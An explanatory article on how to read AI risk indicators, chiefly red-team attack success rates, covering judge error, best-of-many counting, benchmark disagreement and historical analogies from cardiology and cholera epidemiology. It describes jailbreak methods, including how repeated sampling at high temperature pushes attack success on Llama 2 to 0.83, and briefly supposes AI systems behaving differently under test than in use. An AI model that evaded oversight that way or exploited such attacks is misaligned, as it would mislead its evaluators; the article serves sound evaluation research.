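# How to judge AI risk indicators as evidence: the reliability of the measurement and the truth of the hypothesis behind it

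## What a risk indicator is and the two ways it can mislead

A risk indicator is a measured result that people read as a sign of how likely or how severe harm from an AI system is. AI companies and the outside groups that examine their systems publish such results, including the share of attacks that got past a model's safeguards and the model's score on questions about dangerous viruses. "Risk" here has the meaning that safety engineers give it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this meaning from the standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people.

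Nobody can observe the probability that a new AI system will cause harm, so people measure something they can observe and infer the risk from it. This can go wrong in two ways. The measurement may be wrong, or it may be correct but the belief linking the measured property to harm may be false. Better testing helps with measurement errors, but it doesn't correct a false belief about what the property leads to.

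### From a count to a claim about harm

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out what bad behaviour it will produce. It usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts or attack goals that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another AI model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines several published rates. One comes from Chu and colleagues, who wrote 160 requests intended to violate the usage policies of large AI providers and put them to several models, at first without any trick or disguise. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta and one of the safest in the study, had a rate of 0.31.

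The judge marked about 50 of 160 answers as successes. This count is hard to dispute as a record of what happened.

Most readers treat 0.31 as an estimate of how often the model would comply with harmful requests in general, not just the 160 in the test. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. For the estimate to be good, the 160 requests have to resemble the larger population of harmful requests, and the judge has to mark what an expert applying the policy would mark. Judges make mistakes in both directions. Some of the requests may also not be harmful. Among the 160, Chouldechova and colleagues found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps, which the providers' policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. So some of the 0.31 may come from the model helping with ordinary questions.

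Someone then makes a claim about harm, concluding that the model is unsafe or, more often, that it is less safe than a rival with a lower rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an evaluative claim, and they use an example to show that precise measurement does little to support it. If a study defined bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a computer could check a million responses without error, but the result would have no bearing on safety. The flaw is obvious in this example, but most jailbreaking studies (studies of attacks that get a model to drop its safeguards) equate safety with refusing harmful prompts, and critics increasingly question whether they should.

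Three terms keep these matters apart. The *reliability* of a procedure is how consistently and accurately it reports the property under test. In psychometrics, the word means consistency alone, so a judge that marks every polite refusal as harmful, every time, would be perfectly reliable. Chouldechova and colleagues also use the word narrowly, for sampling variation, and treat systematic mismeasurement as a problem of "validity". The wider sense suits risk indicators better because consistent errors, like erratic ones, make the number wrong about the model. A *linking generalisation* is the rule that connects the measured property to harm, such as "models that comply with more harmful requests do more harm in use". A *causal hypothesis* explains why the rule should hold. One such hypothesis is that some people who want to do harm lack instructions, a compliant model supplies them, and the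 people act on them.

A rule can hold for years for reasons unrelated to the explanation its users give, and while it holds, they have no particular reason to notice that the explanation is wrong.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the step from a number to a claim about superiority with an imagined clinical trial, in which 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 per cent on the old one. Someone could dispute that step by pointing to side effects or cost, but it is a small one because survival is most of what patients want from a treatment. Red teams measure something further from the harm itself, much as doctors might measure something in living patients and infer from it who will die.

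### Heartbeats that doctors measured well

Many people who survive a heart attack later have premature ventricular beats, which are contractions of the heart's main pumping chambers that come too early. Patients with frequent extra beats die suddenly more often, so the linking generalisation was sound. The causal hypothesis was that the beats themselves cause the deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* reproduces Howick's account, in which an extra beat can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering in which the heart stops pumping. If so, a drug that stopped the beats should prevent some of the deaths.

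The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the trial recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Doctors first looked for a drug and dose that suppressed each patient's premature beats, checking the result with a Holter recorder, a portable device that registers the heart's electrical activity over many hours. Of the 2,309 patients who had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, the drugs suppressed the beats in 1,727, or 75 per cent. Only those patients were then randomly assigned to active drug or placebo.

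The investigators randomised only patients in whom the drug had been shown to lower the indicator. If they had randomised everyone, a disappointing result might have meant that the drugs failed to suppress the beats in enough people, but this design ruled out that explanation.

After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they continued with moricizine under a changed protocol. The final count for encainide and flecainide included some more patients. Journal Watch (1991) reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on either drug (8.3 per cent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Arrhythmia killed 43 of the patients on a drug and 16 of those on placebo. Other heart causes killed 17 and 5, and causes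 outside the heart killed 3 and 5.

Someone who had seen only the heart recordings would presumably have judged the treated patients to be safer. Other signs would not have revealed the mistake, because the two groups had similar rates of fainting, angina, heart failure and non-fatal runs of rapid heartbeat. Only the death rates differed, and the investigators could not identify the mechanism behind the deaths.

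The recordings were good, and the old rule that patients with many extra beats are at greater risk still held after the trial. But the belief that removing the extra beats would remove the risk was wrong. A rule about who is in danger, found by observing patients, can't be relied on to predict what happens when someone changes the indicator.

AI developers routinely intervene to change indicators. For example, a company might train its model on the prompts that got past its safeguards last month until the attack success rate falls, much as doctors used encainide to suppress irregular heartbeats. The fall may be real, but whether harm falls with it depends on the causal hypothesis. A record of past models in which higher rates went with more harm would not settle this, because nobody had deliberately lowered those rates.

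The trial's own finding also has a limited range. Its investigators wrote that they did not know whether it applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's later history, criticizes doctors for nonetheless applying the finding to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had never enrolled.

### Farr's law of elevation

A false hypothesis can also sit underneath an indicator that predicts very well. William Farr was the chief statistician of the General Register Office, which recorded births and deaths in England and Wales, and he made an exhaustive study of the cholera epidemic of 1848–49. Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, describes the discovery that Farr prized most. When he grouped the districts of London by their height above the high-water mark of the Thames, cholera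 deaths fell with height according to a simple formula:

C = C′ × (e′ + 12.8) / (e + 12.8)

C and C′ are the deaths per 10,000 inhabitants in two places, and e and e′ are their elevations in feet. In places at 90 feet, 22 in 10,000 died. From that figure, the formula gives 22 × 102.8 / 22.8, or about 99, for places at 10 feet. The observed figure was 102. Farr's full series is below.

| Elevation (feet) | Calculated deaths per 10,000 | Observed deaths per 10,000 |
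|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

Few indicators in any field fit so well, and Farr had an explanation for the fit. Like most of his medical colleagues, he thought that epidemic diseases entered the body mainly through the lungs, carried by foul air from rotting matter. This air would be thickest beside the river and thin out steadily up the slopes. In a weekly return of December 1853, Farr wrote of dirty water and dirty air sinking towards the bottom of the London basin and sending up "dank vapours". His official report on the epidemic, excerpted in the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, includes an estimate that some four million gallons a day evaporated from the Thames into the air that Londoners breathed. Farr also gave the constant 12.8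 a physical meaning there, reasoning that if people live on average about 13 feet above the ground, mortality is in exact inverse proportion to the height at which they live.

New data then agreed with the law. William Duncan, Liverpool's medical officer, grouped the city's districts by height and found the same relation. When cholera returned to London in 1853–54, the low districts again suffered most. According to *Results of the Cholera in 1854*, a notice in the medical press, an insurer could have used the 1849 figures to set premiums for 1854, charging £12 to insure someone living below 20 feet for £1,000 and £2 for someone living above 100 feet.

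This success did not support the bad-air theory over its main rival. John Snow, a London doctor, held that people caught cholera by swallowing water contaminated by the excrement of earlier victims. People in the low-lying districts on the south bank drank from the tidal Thames, into which the city's sewers emptied, so Snow's theory also predicted the most deaths there, in 1849 and again in 1854. Farr's own report already showed that 15 in 10,000 people had died in six districts that took their water from the Thames upstream at Kew and Hammersmith, compared with 123 in 10,000 in twelve districts that took it between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge. The two groups of districts were about equally crowded. Farr still judged that elevation had "a more constant relation with the mortality" than anything else known.

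Between the epidemics of 1849 and 1854, a change in the water supply made it possible to test the theories against each other. The Lambeth water company moved its intake upstream, beyond most of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company kept pumping at Battersea. In the sub-districts supplied only by Southwark and Vauxhall, deaths rose from 2,261 in 1849 to 2,458 in 1854. In those where the two companies competed house by house, deaths fell from 3,905 to 2,547. The elevation of the ground had not changed. Eyler shows that Farr took these results very seriously and had helped Snow collect some of them. Yet for a time Farr fitted them into his old view, arguing that foul water did harm chiefly because it gave off vapour in every room with a cistern or a tap.

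By 1866 Farr had changed his mind. That year deaths were concentrated in the area served by the East London company, which had been illegally drawing water from a reservoir fouled by sewage, and he was among the first to point to the company. Stepney lost 116 in every 10,000 inhabitants, up from 47 in 1849. The four districts at or below the river's high-water mark, all on the south bank, had rates between 144 and 205 in 1849, among the worst in England. In 1866 their rates were between 1 and 9, well below the London average of 18. An insurer still using the old scale would have charged their residents the highest premium in the city. But Farr kept a modified version of the law in his report on the new epidemic, convinced that such a regular relation had to reveal something fundamental.

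Elevation predicted deaths in London in 1849 because people at low addresses usually had sewage in their drinking water. This held while the pipes and sewers stayed where they were, but once the contaminated supply lay elsewhere, elevation predicted little. Someone who blamed bad air would have been unlikely to foresee the change, because they would have watched the river's temperature and the filth on its banks and had no reason to ask where a water company kept its intake. An AI indicator based on a false explanation could likewise fail unexpectedly whenever developers change how they build models or people change how they use them, and both happen several times a year.

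### What a result is worth when the generalisation is in doubt

How much should a positive test move someone who is unsure of the generalisation? The answer takes a little probability theory.

A test's *true-positive rate* is how often it flags cases that have the property; its *false-positive rate* is how often it flags cases that lack it. The *prior odds* are the odds one gives to danger before seeing the result. Someone who thinks a model has one chance in ten of being dangerous has prior odds of 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the result is if the system is dangerous than if it is acceptable. To get the odds after the test, multiply:

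odds after the result = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The overall pattern of the 1854 epidemic was about equally probable under the bad-air and bad-water theories, so it was little help in choosing between them.

Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of the models that have a certain property and 10 per cent of those that lack it (these numbers are invented). If the linking generalisation is true, dangerous models have the property and acceptable ones do not. If it is false, the property is unrelated to danger, and half of the dangerous models and half of the acceptable ones have it. The test then flags half of each group (half of 90 per cent plus half of 10 per cent).

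Someone certain of the generalisation can calculate the likelihood ratio directly from the test, as 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. Prior odds of 1 to 9 then become even odds, so the probability rises from 10% to 50%.

If the generalisation has only a 50 per cent chance of being true, the probability of a flag is an average over the two possibilities. For a dangerous model it is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 0.70. For an acceptable one it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 0.30. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3, so a flag raises the probability that the model is dangerous from one in ten to only about one in five.

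A perfect test would flag every model with the property and no model without it. The two probabilities would then be 0.75 and 0.25, giving a likelihood ratio of 3, the highest that better measurement can achieve. A flag would raise the probability from one in ten to one in four.

More generally, if g is the probability that the generalisation is true, a perfect test has a likelihood ratio of (1 + g) / (1 − g). The table compares this ratio with that of the imperfect test.

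| Probability that the generalisation is true | Likelihood ratio, test with rates of 90% and 10% | Likelihood ratio, perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 9 |
| 95% | 7.3 | 39 |
| 100% | 9 | no limit |

If the generalisation has a 50 per cent chance of being true, perfecting the test raises the ratio from 2.3 to 3. Keeping the same test but finding enough evidence to raise confidence in the generalisation to 80 per cent raises the ratio to 4.6. When that confidence is already 95 per cent, near the bottom of the table, most of the remaining gain would come from improving the measurement. Where to spend the next month's work therefore depends on whether the measurement or the generalisation is weaker, which can't be determined from a test report that covers only the measurement.

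The same limit applies when the test is repeated. Two positive results from the imperfect test give a combined ratio of 0.61 / 0.21, or 2.9, even if the two runs make their errors independently. The separate ratios cannot be multiplied, 2.3 by 2.3, to give more than 5, because both results depend on the same doubtful generalisation. A hundred further runs would only bring the combined ratio closer to 3. The limit also applies to clean results. If the generalisation has an even chance of being true, a clean result from a perfect test divides the odds of danger by 3 at most, so the one chance in ten falls to about one in 28. If the generalisation were certain, a clean result from the imperfect test would have lowered it to one in 82.

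The arithmetic assumes that whether the generalisation is true is independent of whether this particular model is dangerous, which could easily be false. A person who suspects that AI systems in general behave differently under test than in use has reason both to distrust the generalisation and to fear this model. Suppose that person gives the generalisation a 40 per cent chance of being true if the model is dangerous and a 60 per cent chance if it is acceptable. The limit for a perfect test is then 0.70 / 0.20, or 3.5, so dropping the assumption changes the limit but does not remove it.

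The other assumption, that a false generalisation makes the property irrelevant to danger, affects the result more. The relationship could instead be reversed, as it was in the heart-drug trial, where patients with quieter recordings were more likely to die. If the rule is as likely to be reversed as correct, the imperfect test flags half of the dangerous models and half of the acceptable ones, so a positive result doesn't change the odds that a model is dangerous, however carefully someone measured the property.

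## What a red-team hit rate measures

Red teams increasingly report their results as an attack success rate, which readers mostly use to make comparisons, such as between rival models or between this month's safeguards and last month's. Whether a comparison is fair depends on how the testers produced each number.

To measure a hit rate, a red team must choose a set of harmful requests, an attack method, the number of attempts at each request, a judge, and a rule for combining the attempts into one verdict per request. The attack method may be no more than sending each request unchanged. The rate is usually a share of requests, not of attacks. A team that makes 50 attempts at each of 160 requests has made 8,000 attacks, but it reports the fraction of the 160 requests that were judged successes.

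The combining rule gets the least attention in published work, and different rules answer different questions.

| Combining rule | Question that the rate answers |
|---|---|
| One response per request | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| Best of K responses | For what share of requests does at least one of K attempts succeed? |
| Best single attack | If the attacker must use the same attack on every request, what share succeeds with the most effective one? |

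Researchers don't agree on what to call these hit rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one team used "Top-1" for the best result on each request and another used it for the best single attack.

Two red-team hit rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities, a condition called conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. To define the quantity, testers have to specify which responses count as harmful, which population of requests they care about, and what resources and information the attacker has. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail on coherence, however many patients it enrolled. Red-team studies make similar comparisons fairly often.

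The requests alone can make a measurement invalid. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in the category of political activities succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy that was probably in force. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, clearly not break it for two, and be borderline for seven. Many of the ten ask whether the model *can* do something, so a model may answer "yes" and ask for details without doing anything forbidden. In Chu and colleagues' published sample answers, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

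Hit rates are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests. A higher rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder.

### The best of 392 responses against one

Huang and colleagues tested two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. They concluded that their method was more effective.

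Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the team had counted hits. For Generation Exploitation, the team sampled eight responses under each of 49 model settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge ruled on that one. For the rival method, the judge saw a single response per request.

The effect of this difference is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

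1 − (1 − p)^K

If a request works one time in a hundred (p = 0.01) and is tried 392 times (K = 392), the probability that it works at least once, and so counts as a success, is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

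So 0.89 and 0.31 do not show which method works better. Generation Exploitation may still be better, but finding out would require counting both in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also taking the best of 392 for the rival method, which generates 500 versions of each attack as it runs.

They also ran an experiment to see where the high rate came from. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings, using two sizes of Llama 2. The rate for single responses stayed near 0.2 under almost all the settings. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which controls how random the model's responses are. These results partly contradict Huang and colleagues' claim that some settings make a model more vulnerable when measured by single responses.

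The success rate over 49 attempts can rise while the single-response rate stays flat. In an invented example, Model A always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80, while Model B has a one-in-five chance of complying with any request each time it is made. Both have a single-response rate of 0.20, but over 49 attempts Model A's rate is still 0.20 and Model B's is practically 1. Raising the temperature made Llama 2 somewhat less like Model A and more like Model B. Many requests that had often worked now worked less often, and more of those that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working, enough to succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

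If repetition alone raises the hit rate this much, an elaborate attack should have to beat plain repetition before anyone credits it with finding a weakness. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, each allowed about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of one attempt at the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues instead sent the same 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and counted the best result for each request, which gave a success rate of 0.83. On that model, the most successful of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 0.88, give or take 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses, but studies of model judges give some reason to doubt this.

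### What an imperfect judge does to the rate

Suppose that a is the true rate, the share of responses that an expert applying the policy would call harmful. For single responses, the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) then determine the rate that testers should expect to report:

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true hit rate, 0.5, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's responses. The expected measured hit rates still differ, at 0.46 and 0.60. These figures determine the judge's two error rates for each system, which the table shows.

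| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A reader would conclude that System A is safer, when in fact the judge is merely quicker to cry harm at System B's style of answer. Knowing that the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both doesn't help. Someone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion by solving the equation for a:

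a = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for System B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5.

The correction needs the judge's error rates for the particular model and attack, which testers can estimate only by having people label some of the responses. Studies rarely report these rates. The correction also works badly when the judge is inaccurate. If the true-positive rate is 0.55 and the false-positive rate is 0.45, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of 0.02 in the reported hit rate becomes an error of 0.20 in the corrected one. If the two rates are equal, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no formula can recover the true hit rate from the flags.

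Judge error also distorts the hit rate most when models are fairly safe. If System A's judge scores a model whose true rate is 0.02, the expected reported rate is 0.76 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.98, or 0.172, and more than nine in ten of the flagged responses are harmless. Halving the true rate to 0.01 lowers the expected reported rate only to 0.166.

A best-of-392 hit rate also partly measures the judge's false positives, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to mark a harmless response as harmful. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per response and independent errors, a model that never produced anything harmful would still "fail" on about 98 per cent of requests after 392 attempts at each. The errors probably aren't independent, since a judge that misreads one answer to a request is likely to misread similar answers, so the real figure would be lower.

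Published results show that judges treat models differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges marked one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of declining as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. They also used two judges to score one attack on two other Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 per cent, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

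### Model judges on responses to attacks

Developers usually validate a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of responses, and agreement tends to be high. An attack may produce garbled or evasive text unlike anything in that set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits how judges perform on such text.

The researchers took 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, and tested them on four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using five kinds of attack. People scored 6,642 of the responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The researchers scored 2,370 of these themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts. They compared four widely used model judges with the human labels, using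 a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

Guessing would be right half the time on such a selection. One judge was right 45 per cent of the time for unaltered requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and 58 per cent on the larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge declares harm did not solve the problem. On a common measure of how well scores separate two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, another judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Even when the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, average accuracy rose to only 70 per cent.

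These errors changed which attack looked strongest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful. In one comparison, an attack that relies on very many attempts ranked highest before the correction and lowest after it. Multiplying by precision removes false positives but doesn't add back harmful responses that the judge missed. For single responses, the product equals TPR × a. For System A above, this gives 0.38, which is too low, while the fuller formula gives 0.5.

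The phrase "coin flip" describes near-chance accuracy on a hard subset of the responses an attack produces. People labelled only responses that another model judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that judges presumably classify well. Accuracy on this subset still matters a great deal, because only flagged responses raise a success rate. The audit also can't measure how often StrongREJECT misses harm, because it excluded the responses StrongREJECT didn't flag.

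The paper is inconsistent about how many false alarms there were. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but gives the harmful ones as 78 per cent of the total and the harmless ones as 22 per cent, and it calls the two groups relatively balanced. If the counts are right, people found harm in only about a fifth of the responses StrongREJECT had flagged. The paper also says that responses become scarcer as the harm score rises, which fits the counts better than the percentages.

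The labellers scored whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as "harmful". This is a sensible way to study refusal. But if harm comes from people who lack working instructions and get them from a model, some of the audit's genuine successes would not lead to harm.

### Judges that repeat their mistakes

An easy way to check a model judge is to run it twice and see whether it gives the same verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show that this can reveal little. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 model judges from nine providers, in 118 runs. In most of the tasks, the judge had to choose the better of two answers, so the researchers could swap the order and see whether it still picked the same answer.

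Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, used as judges, each had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but heavily favoured one answer position. A judge with no position bias would pick the answer shown first half the time. Gemini's rate differed from half by 0.125, and Qwen's by 0.192. Both would pass a consistency check because they repeated the same bias on every run.

Raw agreement with people can also flatter a judge, since two raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, p_e, from the observed agreement, p_o, and rescaling:

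κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

On MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons, Norman and colleagues found kappa between 34 and 41 percentage points below raw agreement for all 21 judges. Chance agreement probably accounts for only part of the gap. With two equally common verdicts, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, but the judges with about that much agreement had kappas near 0.5. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people scored as ties, which may explain some of the rest. A judge's rank on one set of tasks was also a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on a set with objectively correct answers.

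Asking a judge to vote several times doesn't help much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that one small judge was 46.3 per cent accurate with a single vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five. The gains were small because the votes nearly always shared the same errors. Panels of different judges also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports something similar for harm, where judges were nearly unanimous on some requests but still disagreed with the human labels.

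Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges that Yang and colleagues tested, still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Replacing the judge can also change the scores even when the responses stay the same. A company that upgrades its judge between two versions of a product can't tell whether a fall in the hit rate came from the product unless it runs both judges on the same responses.

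Some evaluators have turned to reliability coefficients from educational testing, which can be calculated without an answer key. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists whose correct verdicts were known. One standard coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Since a perfect marker gets practically the same value, 0.52 can't measure how well the model marks. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from about 0.01 to 0.68.

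When checked against the answer key, the judge's verdicts were wrong about 4.7 per cent of the time. The judge marked 10.4 per cent of the points that were absent from an answer as present, but only 0.1 per cent of the points that were present as absent. The correction formula uses the corresponding false-positive rate of 0.104 and true-positive rate of 0.999, and Zhu recommends reporting both.

Norman, Yang and Zhu all studied judges of general quality or correctness, not harm, so those judges' error rates shouldn't be applied to red teaming.

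### Whether a lower rate means a safer model

A careful team can count attempts in the same way for every model, check the requests against the policy and correct for the judge's errors. Its comparison of hit rates still depends on the generalisation that a model with a lower rate is safer.

The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Model A always complies with the same 20 requests in 100 and never with the other 80. Suppose Model B instead complies with each request one time in a hundred. B then has a lower hit rate than A on single responses, 0.01 against 0.20, but a higher one over 392 attempts, 0.98 against 0.20. Both sets of rates are correct. Which model is safer in use depends on how persistent the attackers are and whether anything stops them. Someone running a downloaded copy can keep trying for hours, while a company that monitors its service might close an account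 after a handful of attempts. Each hit rate reflects one assumption about how many attempts an attacker gets, and that assumption is often unstated.

If a better score on any refusal test meant a safer model, different refusal tests should rank models in roughly the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure, dropped eight whose rankings were uninformative or unreliable, and compared the rankings from the rest. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one ranking reverses the other.

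Capability tests with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but for tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, the correlations varied widely and were often near zero or negative. This pattern held separately for models released before and after October 2024. If safety is a single scale and two refusal tests rank models in opposite orders, a lower hit rate can't mean greater safety on both.

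For 37 of the benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also analyzed answers to individual questions. They fitted one statistical model that gave each AI system a single score across a pair of tests, and another that gave it a separate score for each test. They then compared how well the two models predicted answers held back from the fitting. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved prediction by 0.012 for capability tests with the same label and by 0.032 for safety tests with the same label. Both gains are small, but the safety tests clearly had less in common than the capability tests did.

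Weak agreement between tests could mean that some of them measure badly, or that "refusal" or "bias" covers several properties, each of which a different test measures well. Desai and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish these explanations, and they don't treat the low correlations as evidence that the tests are poorly constructed. In the first case the bad tests need repair, but in the second each property needs its own score, because averaging the scores would lose the information about each property.

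The study is better at detecting a test whose scores behave like those of a different kind of test. One bias benchmark, BBQ, includes questions like who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

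How a test is scored also seems to matter. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to see whether a shared label or a shared scoring format better predicted that two tests would rank models similarly. When they grouped the tests into three formats (multiple choice, exact matching and model-judged), the coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared label. When they used only two groups, model-judged and all others, it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for label.

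The larger gap supports only a limited conclusion, because the model-judged tests in this comparison were almost exactly the refusal tests. The main exception was a multiple-choice test of refusal, which ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did. With so few tests that have only one of the two features, the regression has little data to separate the effect of the refusal label from that of the format. The multiple-choice refusal test is still a reason for caution. Its format may distort the measurement, or picking the safe answer from a list may be a different ability from declining a dangerous request.

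They also found a strong positive correlation between how often models refused harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones that merely sounded dangerous. A model could therefore get a low hit rate by being generally reluctant to answer. That may be acceptable to someone worried only about misuse, but it makes a low rate weaker evidence that the model can tell dangerous requests from innocent ones. This is a reason to test both kinds of request together.

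Desai and colleagues compared tests with other tests and had no record of the harm each model later caused, so their results cannot show which ranking, if any, matches that harm. A hit rate that passes the checks on counting and judging supports only the claim that one model complied less often than another with these requests, under this attack and with this many attempts. To draw a conclusion about harm, someone also has to argue that the requests resemble what people with bad intentions ask for, and that a refusal leaves those people less able to do harm.

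### Finding examples without a rate

Many red teamers would reply that they never meant to estimate anything. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and a flaw is worth fixing whether it appears in one response in ten or one in ten thousand. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", in which the result is the harmful response itself. A person can read that response and decide whether it is harmful, so the judge's average error rates are irrelevant, and a single confirmed case is enough to refute a claim that the model never responds that way.

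Collecting examples of harm and measuring how often attacks succeed call for different methods. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on models from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The exercises differed in what they looked for, who took part, and how much time and access the testers had. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce. That is a reasonable way to collect examples quickly, but a rate calculated from their attempts would mostly reflect which harms they chose to try, and subjects that took longer to attack might go untested.

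Feffer and colleagues want organisers to decide beforehand whether a red-team exercise is meant to illustrate a few weaknesses, search for a broad range of them or assess the risk of a particular one. Only the last purpose clearly calls for a hit rate. A single flaw found in a broad search can justify a repair, but if the search finds nothing, the organisers have to ask how likely it was to find a flaw that was there.

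## What finding no harmful output shows

Suppose a red team gives a model all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and the judge finds no harmful response. How reassuring this is depends on how often a dangerous model would get the same result, which for rare kinds of harm is most of the time.

### The highest harm rate that fits a clean result

Let p be the model's harm rate, the share of such requests that get a harmful response. The probability that n independent responses are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. A model with a harm rate of 1 per cent would give only harmless responses to 520 requests about 0.5 per cent of the time, but one with a rate of 0.1 per cent would do so 59 per cent of the time.

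Statisticians usually summarise a clean result with a 95 per cent upper bound. This is the harm rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

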